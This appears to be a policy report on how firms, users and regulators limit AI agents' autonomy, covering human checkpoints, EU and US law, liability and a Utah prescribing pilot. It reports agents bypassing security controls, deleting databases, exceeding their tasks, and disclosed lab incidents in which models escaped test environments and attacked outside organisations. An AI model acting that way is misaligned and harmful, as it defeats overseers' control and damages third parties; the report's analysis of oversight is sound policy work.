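Accounts of how Amazon responded to outages in March 2026 conflict. Its shopping site had several serious outages in one week that month, including a six-hour outage that prevented customers from checking out, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. An internal note described a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported a new approval rule. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need such approval,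 that only one of the incidents was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. The reported rule is therefore weak evidence that the outages led Amazon to restrict its agents.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The count also doesn't give a failure rate, which would require knowing how many agents are in use.

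### Do people delegate less after a failure?

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied what users regard as failures. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells agents. They used an AI model to search 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for cases in which an agent handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. The search produced 6,623 examples in 23 categories, from ignored instructions to leaked data. They then showed scenarios based on these examples to 73 people who often delegate work to agents.

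Participants who had experienced a type of failure were more willing to delegate afterwards than those who only thought it plausible, by nearly 0.9 points on a five-point scale. They also considered the failure less serious and easier to notice.

Participants may have learned from experience that most failures are manageable. But the study recruited frequent users, so it would have missed anyone who gave up on agents after a disaster. Participants were much less forgiving of agents that bypass security controls, rating their willingness to delegate after such a failure at 2.14 out of 5. Between 14 and 17 people judged each type of failure, so the results for single types are rough.

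People who had only imagined a failure more often proposed restricting the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one more often rewrote their instructions or checked the results by hand. New instructions were the most common remedy overall, at 36% of those proposed, although ignored instructions were the second most common failure in the Reddit data. Removing an agent's access to a database prevents it from deleting the database even if it ignores its instructions.

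People can only respond to failures they notice. Across the 23 categories, participants expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to spot. Users notice flattery and find it annoying, but they may see no sign that an agent has switched off a security check. Customer complaints are therefore likely to understate the most serious failures.

### How much freedom did firms give their own agents?

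Before the large agent teams of 2026, firms checked most of the agents they built at short intervals. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents, reached mostly through conferences, courses and professional networks. They based their main results on 86 systems that were in use or in a pilot, and interviewed the teams behind 20 systems.

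Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% reported that their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% reported fewer than five. The margin of error is about 12 percentage points. The survey ran from July to October 2025, when the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, so its results are a baseline rather than a description of current practice.

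In 16 of the 20 cases, the interviewed team also set the agent's sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helped clinicians obtain insurance approval, for example, looked up the patient's coverage, reviewed the medical need and then identified risks. It had some freedom within each task but couldn't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in an isolated environment with automated tests.

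The reasons firms gave for these limits mostly concern reliability, so the limits may not show that firms value human control for its own sake. In the survey, 38% ranked technical performance, including reliability, as their main challenge, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. The limits are also close to what a firm would choose just to save money. In the ten-step example, the cheapest schedule for an agent that succeeded at 90% of steps had a check after every five steps.

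If firms keep checkpoints mainly because agents are unreliable, they will remove the checkpoints as agents improve. Pan and colleagues think human involvement may remain a deliberate design choice, partly because experts have to judge work that automated tests can't. In 74% of the systems with data on evaluation, people checked the agent's output. Tests can quickly show whether code works, though, which helps explain why coding agents now run for hundreds of steps while an agent handling insurance work may still wait for a clinician.

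Even in software development, most firms let agents do little by themselves in early 2026. At the median company in Jellyfish's data, autonomous agents opened about 2% of pull requests. At the 90th percentile, the share rose from 10% in January to 35% in April. Some of the firms near 2% may have refused to give agents more freedom, while others may just not have done so yet.

Administrators can turn a firm's caution into a rule. In Claude Code, for example, they can turn off auto mode for everyone. An impatient employee can't drop such a rule as easily as a personal preference, but someone has to defend it when other teams deliver faster.

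### The work of supervising

One Reddit user quoted by Mittal and colleagues checks most of an agent's actions because it departs from the request so often, and estimates that this takes several times longer than doing the work alone. The researchers also asked participants how they deal with failures. One participant, who had discarded an agent's changes and redone the work by hand, now reads every change instead of trusting the agent's summary. Another sets time limits and requires approval before the agent expands a task.

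Both of these people rated the failure near the bottom of the seriousness scale and would delegate again. They seem to accept the extra supervision as part of the job. Firms that count only finished tasks may not notice this supervision.

Having to supervise agents is probably one reason people run few of them at once. Jellyfish found that 84% of active users never had more than two agents working at the same time. Even the small group who launched four or more spent over 80% of their session time on a single agent. Jellyfish concludes that human attention is the obstacle. The data fit that explanation, but some users may not have had four separate jobs to delegate.

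A tired supervisor can easily get relief by running fewer agents or watching them less. Watching them less is more attractive when it seems to produce more. Among the longest 1% of Claude Code sessions in Jellyfish's data, those with little human intervention added about 11 times as many net lines of code as closely supervised ones. But people intervene more when an agent is struggling, so much of that gap may come from differences in task difficulty. Lines of code are also a poor measure of value, particularly when nobody has read them.

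Vendors point to customers who want fewer interruptions. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, for example, it cited Garner Health, Adobe and Nuro. These companies are evidence of demand, but Anthropic chose them and had no reason to feature a customer who tried auto mode and turned it off.

The Reddit data suggest the opposite. Mittal and colleagues found 774 complaints about agents that went beyond the task or took a consequential step without asking, and 81 about agents that asked for permission or input unnecessarily. Participants in the follow-up study also rated unnecessary questions among the least serious failures, at 1.93 out of 5, compared with 4.24 for bypassing security.

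People are more likely to post about a deleted file than about an unnecessary prompt, so the ratio exaggerates the difference. Anthropic's figures on bypass mode show that many users turn prompts off. They seem to want agents that ask only about important things. Approval settings allow this only crudely, because users have to decide in advance what is important.

Complaints about the agents' use of time and money have grown too. Agents that kept running without making progress were the largest category in the Reddit data, at 15% of the examples. The wider group, which also includes wasted resources and stopping too early, grew by about 0.6 percentage points a month as a share of all complaints. An agent looping all night is a problem of supervision as well as cost, because someone who checked every hour would have stopped it. An automatic spending limit would also stop it, without anyone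 monitoring the agent.

### Which objections reduce autonomy?

Customers who object to cost mostly affect the price of autonomy. A budget can reduce the number of agents or the length of a run, but it doesn't require anyone to approve an action, and a fixed budget allows more agent work whenever tokens get cheaper. After a 41% price cut, Uber would have to lower its $1,500 limit to about $890 to restrict use as much as before. A firm that set its limit to control a bill has no reason to lower it when prices fall.

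Damage limits agents' autonomy more when a firm responds by adding an approval step, as Amazon did with peer review of access to live systems. Railway's delay protects customers without restricting agents, and it may be the better safeguard for deletions. It wouldn't help with a leaked customer list or a wrong payment to a stranger, because waiting can't undo either one. To prevent those, a firm has to restrict the agent's access or have a person approve the action.

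Firms that want control have done the most to limit autonomy, by fixing the sequence of tasks and checking agents' work often. But builders in the 2025 survey named technical performance, including reliability, as their main challenge more often than compliance or governance, and that worry should fade as agents improve. Supervising agents is also a strain, which works against these limits because the easiest way to relieve it is to stop watching. Customers are therefore most likely to keep a checkpoint where a mistake would seriously harm them and be hard to reverse, and where they can see that the agent caused it.

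## Do regulators push back?

Firms have good reason to keep a checkpoint when a mistake would hurt them, so the law matters more when a mistake would hurt someone else, such as a person whose loan application an agent rejects. A rule can limit delegation itself by restricting its depth, the number of agents, the length of an unattended run or the removal of human checkpoints. Or it can make harm more expensive through fines or damages and let firms decide how much to delegate. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the American state laws on frontier AI cap the depth of delegation or the number of agents running at once, though a few rules protect particular checkpoints.

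### A power to stop, but rarely a duty to approve

The AI Act has the EU's most detailed rules on human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the provision as of July 27, 2026, requires makers of "high-risk" systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. People must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it safely. Oversight must also match the system's risks and level of autonomy, so a more autonomous agent needs stronger measures.

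These are powers to intervene, and the system can usually keep running until someone uses them. The developer in the billing example had this kind of power, watching the agent change the database but not having to approve the change. Article 14 requires a checkpoint only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing and border control.

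An agent is harder to stop when it has subagents. A stop button that halted the lead agent but left 20 subagents running would not bring the system to a safe state. Claude Code's spending limit had a similar fault until July. Even with a working button, if someone stops an agent after it has sent 300 of 500 refunds, a safe state probably also requires a record of which ones went out.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also sets out duties for firms that use high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it has become a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

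Article 14's oversight requirement could indirectly limit how many agents a firm runs at once. If one person can properly oversee only five agents, a firm with 50 needs ten overseers. But the Act sets no such ratio and leaves firms free to organise their own staff. Nor does it specify whether someone must be on duty when an always-on agent starts work at night. Article 14 will significantly limit unattended runs if regulators decide that "effectively overseen" requires someone on duty, but it will limit them very little if regulators accept an overseer who reads the logs the next morning.

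### Which agents count as high-risk?

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its maker intends it for one of the uses the Act lists in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit and public benefits. Software development is not one of the eight, so these rules would cover an agent that ranks job applicants but normally not one that rewrites billing code. Most of the evidence on long unattended runs comes from coding agents, so the Act's strongest oversight duties largely do not apply where delegation has gone furthest.

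In May 2026 the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) addressed two ways a company might try to avoid the high-risk label. One is to split the work among several agents. For example, one subagent might extract facts from CVs, another score them and a third write a shortlist. The draft guidelines treat linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as a single system, even if one of them, like the subagent that extracts facts, might look like a harmless preparatory tool by itself. A company therefore couldn't escape the rules by delegating more deeply.

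The other is to add a person who approves the result. Under the draft, that alone doesn't change the classification, because human involvement doesn't alter what the system is for. This removes one incentive to appoint a reviewer who approves everything. It also means a firm gets no lighter treatment for having a careful reviewer.

The draft's general principles may matter more to sellers of general-purpose agents. If a company markets a system as suitable for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service wouldn't help if the advertising showed the agent sorting job applications. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that organisations regularly ask whether this makes tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT high-risk. A vendor can avoid the high-risk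 label by clearly excluding such uses everywhere it describes the product. A customer who then turns the agent into a hiring tool may take on the vendor's legal obligations.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission took comments on the draft until July 23.

There has also been doubt about whether the Act's definitions fit agents. *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, feared the definitions might miss agents' autonomous actions. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* responds with the preliminary view that agents need no category of their own because the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them.

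On this reading, some rules already apply to agents. Since August 2, an agent that deals with people generally has to make clear that it is an AI, and the European Commission (2026) mentions agents by name when presenting its guidelines on this duty. Disclosure helps those people but doesn't add a checkpoint. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also help place it in the Act's class of models with "systemic risk", whose developers must assess and reduce large-scale dangers. This affects what OpenAI and Anthropic must do before they release a model, but it doesn't limit how many copies a customer can run overnight.

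### The oversight rules arrive late

The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and on August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, a delay of 16 months, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, a delay of 12 months. Until December 2027, a company can use an AI agent for hiring in the EU without the stop button or trained overseers that Articles 14 and 26 will require.

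Sixteen months is a long time for these products. Claude Code's default delegation depth rose and fell again within about six weeks. Firms are redesigning their workflows around agents, and by late 2027 some will have removed the points where a person could usefully step in. Restoring those points will cost more than keeping them would have. The Act is also more lenient toward systems that were on the market before its rules apply, unless their design changes significantly. Agents change so often that this leniency may protect few of them, though it is debatable whether a new model inside the same product is a significant change.

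### Automated decisions about people

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Unless an exception applies, an agent therefore can't cut off someone's electricity without human involvement, though it can probably send them a bill reminder on its own.

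The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly agreed. When a firm relies on the contract or agreement exception, it must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result. Human review then comes after the decision, and the person affected has to request it. If an agent refuses 1,000 applications and 2% of the applicants object, staff review 20 refusals. Some of the other 980 applicants may have had a good case but not known they could ask.

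Adding a person at the end of a chain of agents doesn't necessarily satisfy Article 22. European data protection authorities have advised that the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, so a token approval doesn't count. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. By the same logic, a subagent's score could be the automated decision, even if a lead agent and then an employee handle the case later.

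Article 22 may be rewritten. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions and opposes the proposed change. It warns that the change could make automated decisions the default in employment, credit and access to services, and reduce human intervention to a formality. EDRi campaigns on these issues, so its forecast is a worst case. But the proposal concerns the test for when a firm may leave people out of a decision, which is the part of the article that matters here.

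### Agents that left their test environments

The first real test of the AI Act's enforcement powers concerns agents that no customer was using. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

The European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It did so after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews.

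Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission had not opened them as of December 6. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent the requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

A case could fail on the law's scope. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute this. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Stanciuc cites the opposing view of Bloomberg's sources that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The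 exemption makes sense for an experiment that stays in the laboratory, but it is harder to defend once the model being tested has broken into another company's computers.

The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its annual sales, or €15 million if that is higher. A company with sales of €20 billion could owe €600 million, enough to pay for a great deal of containment. The Act also lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or restrict a model's sale, and the Commission could conceivably use that power to demand limits on autonomy. Otherwise, even a successful case would mainly affect how laboratories isolate their tests, and would change nothing for a customer who lets a released agent run for ten hours.

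### American laws aimed at the largest developers

US state laws focus on the companies that train the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers.

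SB 53 deals with autonomy. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's or user's control, and a model carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Developers must also assess the risk from models they use internally, and the escapes under scrutiny in Europe happened during internal use. But the law covers only risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the deletion of PocketOS's database falls far below that threshold.

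New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

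None of the three laws limits how a customer delegates. A bank could run 500 agents with no human checkpoints and breach none of them, because the duties fall on the developer. The laws could still affect delegation indirectly, since an auditor might find that a vendor had promised safeguards for long unattended runs and then switched them off. But the fines are small. The maximum for a first violation of the RAISE Act is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company that just meets the threshold.

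Federal legislation is less advanced. *The strongest AI bills yet*, from the AI policy publication Transformer (2026), compares the three main proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator that could block dangerous models, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. That approval would be a human check on the model as a whole, before any customer delegates work to it.

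### Who pays when an agent acts by itself?

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, covers far more firms than SB 53. It applies to anyone who develops, modifies or uses AI that allegedly causes harm, and it bars the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If a shop's agent charges a customer $2,000 for an order that doesn't exist and the customer sues, the shop can't defend itself by arguing that nobody told the agent to do it.

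AB 316 mainly prevents a firm from using deep delegation as an excuse. Without it, each extra layer of agents between the manager and the act might have made that excuse more plausible. The law doesn't make the shop automatically liable. The customer still has to prove the case, and the shop can still argue that it took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame.

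In moral philosophy, Baum and colleagues argue that someone who sets an agent to work must answer for what it does even when they are not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions beforehand. By this they mean that the person owes an explanation, which is a lesser obligation than owing damages.

Liability lets the firm choose the number of checkpoints, but it can change that choice. In the earlier ten-step example, a firm that bore $100 of the $1,000 harm from each bad action paid $43 per job with one check and $61 with ten. If the firm expected to bear $200 instead, its cost with one check would rise to $67 per job, and checking every step would be cheaper. A modest increase in the chance of losing a lawsuit could lead the firm to restore nine checkpoints.

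The effect weakens as agents improve. When each step is 98% reliable, checking every step pays for itself once the expected cost per bad action reaches about $175. At 99.9% reliability, that threshold rises to roughly $4,400. The higher threshold is reasonable when the harm is a wrong invoice, since so few occur, but it is less reassuring when a rare error could ruin a customer, particularly if the firm is too small to pay the damages or the customer never learns that an agent was involved.

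The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If a customer's agent broke into a stranger's server, the stranger could sue the company that trained the model. This could greatly affect checkpoints, because most people keep the defaults that vendors set. A vendor liable for such accidents would have a reason to restore a permission prompt that no customer had asked for. However, most of the draft's measures would start only 18 months after it became law, and its text may change a great deal before then.

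The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after December 9, 2026. People who suffer injury or property damage from a defective product won't have to prove that the maker was negligent. But the directive excludes damage to property and data used for professional purposes, so a startup couldn't use it to claim compensation for its deleted database.

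### Utah's schedule for removing a doctor

Rules for particular professions come closer to regulating checkpoints themselves. On October 5, 2026, a pilot began in Utah in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients. The state gave its approval on terms that Becker's Hospital Review (2026) describes in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and a doctor's role shrinks in stages:

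1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it takes effect.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a doctor reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
3. From then on, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

The first stage is a true checkpoint. In the second, someone still reviews every case, but the patient may already be using the wrong cream. In the third, most patients' prescriptions get no human review. Utah therefore does regulate how quickly the vendor can remove human checkpoints. The procedure resembles the one some of Anthropic's teams use, except that the vendor can't shorten the first stage when it gets busy.

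The number of patients determines how rare an error the doctors are likely to find. If they see no serious error in the first 100 patients, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 3%. After 500 patients without one, the limit falls to 0.6%. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of not appearing in the first 500.

The doctor has to catch the rest through the weekly sample. Suppose the AI treats 200 patients a week and a doctor checks 20 of them. If an update to the AI caused errors in 1% of cases, the doctor would take five or six weeks on average to find the first one, and by then about 11 patients would have received a wrong prescription. That is probably acceptable for acne creams but would not be for blood thinners, so the short list of treatments protects patients at least as much as the doctor does.

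California has a stricter rule for health insurance. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an insurer's software may not deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. A licensed doctor or another qualified health professional has to make that decision, and this requirement doesn't expire, however reliable the software becomes.

A rule like this ensures that a person makes the decision, but not that they make it carefully. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), a joint investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims flagged by an algorithm over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If it is right, the algorithm effectively made decisions that were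 nominally the doctors'.

### Voluntary standards and rules in Asia

In the US, the federal standards agency NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 that imposes no duties on anyone. The initiative, run by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, covers security, identity and how agents connect to one another. Identity matters in a long chain of delegation because a bank that receives a payment order from an agent needs to know whose agent it is and what that person authorised. Good standards would make a bad order easier to trace and refuse. They would also make it safer for firms to connect more agents, so they could well increase delegation.

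Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, gives more specific advice on checkpoints. It recommends that organisations restrict each agent's tools and data at the outset, name the people responsible for it, and decide which actions need human approval. Its examples include irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. It also recommends testing whether human oversight works. The framework is voluntary, so it helps firms that already want such limits, and courts or customers can use it as a benchmark for other firms.

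China's 2021 personal information law contains a right similar to Article 22 of the GDPR. When an automated decision has a major effect on someone, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. China's 2023 measures on generative AI concentrate on content, training data and security. They apply to services offered to the public, so they may not cover an agent that works inside a company's own systems.

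The table sets the main rules against the test of whether they limit delegation itself.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 | Direct limit on delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Makers and users of high-risk systems | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 | A person must be able to stop the system; two people confirm biometric matches |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Firms making serious decisions about people | In force | A human decision, or human review on request |
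| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | In force, or from January 2027 | None |
| AB 316 | Developers and users of AI | In force | None |
| SAFE AI Act | AI developers | Discussion draft | None on how customers delegate |
| SB 1120 | Health insurers in California | In force | A health professional decides on medical necessity |
| Utah pilot | Nolla Health | Running | A doctor approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients |
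| Singapore's framework | Nobody (voluntary) | Published | Recommends approval of irreversible actions |

### Should the law require approvals?

In its February study of agent autonomy, Anthropic argued against laws that would make people approve every action an agent takes, because they would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. It wants regulators to focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and step in when needed. Article 14 of the EU AI Act already takes much the same approach for most high-risk systems.

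Anthropic sells more when agents wait less, but the argument is sound within its limits. People approve nearly all the prompts they see, and the testers in Anthropic's own study let most dangerous commands through. Requiring more prompts by law would mostly make people click more. Baum and colleagues also give a reason that applies even when reviewers are alert. Existing ideas of oversight, including those behind Article 14, rely on identifiable moments when a person can step in, and an agent that works continuously has few of them. Baum and colleagues propose rules written in advance and revised later, which they argue could satisfy Article 14.

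Those rules keep some approvals, since they include conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. Who chooses those conditions is an open question. A firm will choose them well when a mistake would hurt the firm itself, but less well when it would hurt a stranger. Damages can correct this if the stranger can be compensated, but they can't make medical records private again after an agent has published them.

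The case for a legal requirement is therefore strongest for actions that are irreversible and could seriously harm people outside the firm. Such a requirement needn't take much time. In Anthropic's sample of agents built on its models, 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. If the same share held for an agent that takes 1,000 actions, eight would be irreversible. Approving all 1,000 at six seconds each would take 100 minutes. Reviewing only those eight for five minutes each would take 40 minutes and give the reviewer time to think, and most of the eight would probably be emails too trivial to need a legal checkpoint.

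Lawmakers would have to define "irreversible", and firms would look for gaps. An agent forbidden to make a $10,000 payment alone might make 100 payments of $100. One possible answer is to judge linked actions by their joint purpose, as the Commission's draft guidelines do. Other firms would respond more usefully by making their actions reversible. Railway delays deletions by 48 hours, which would put most of them outside such a rule, and a bank could likewise hold an agent's payments to new recipients for a day. A good requirement would reward this and reserve the human checkpoint for actions that nobody can undo.

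A required approval can also turn into a 1.2-second approval. Regulators could prevent some of this by testing the reviewers, as Mitchell and colleagues propose for employers. An insurer or a hospital would insert known errors into the queue and report how many its staff caught. This would demand more than any of the rules in the table, which require a person to be present or able to act but don't measure whether that person notices anything.
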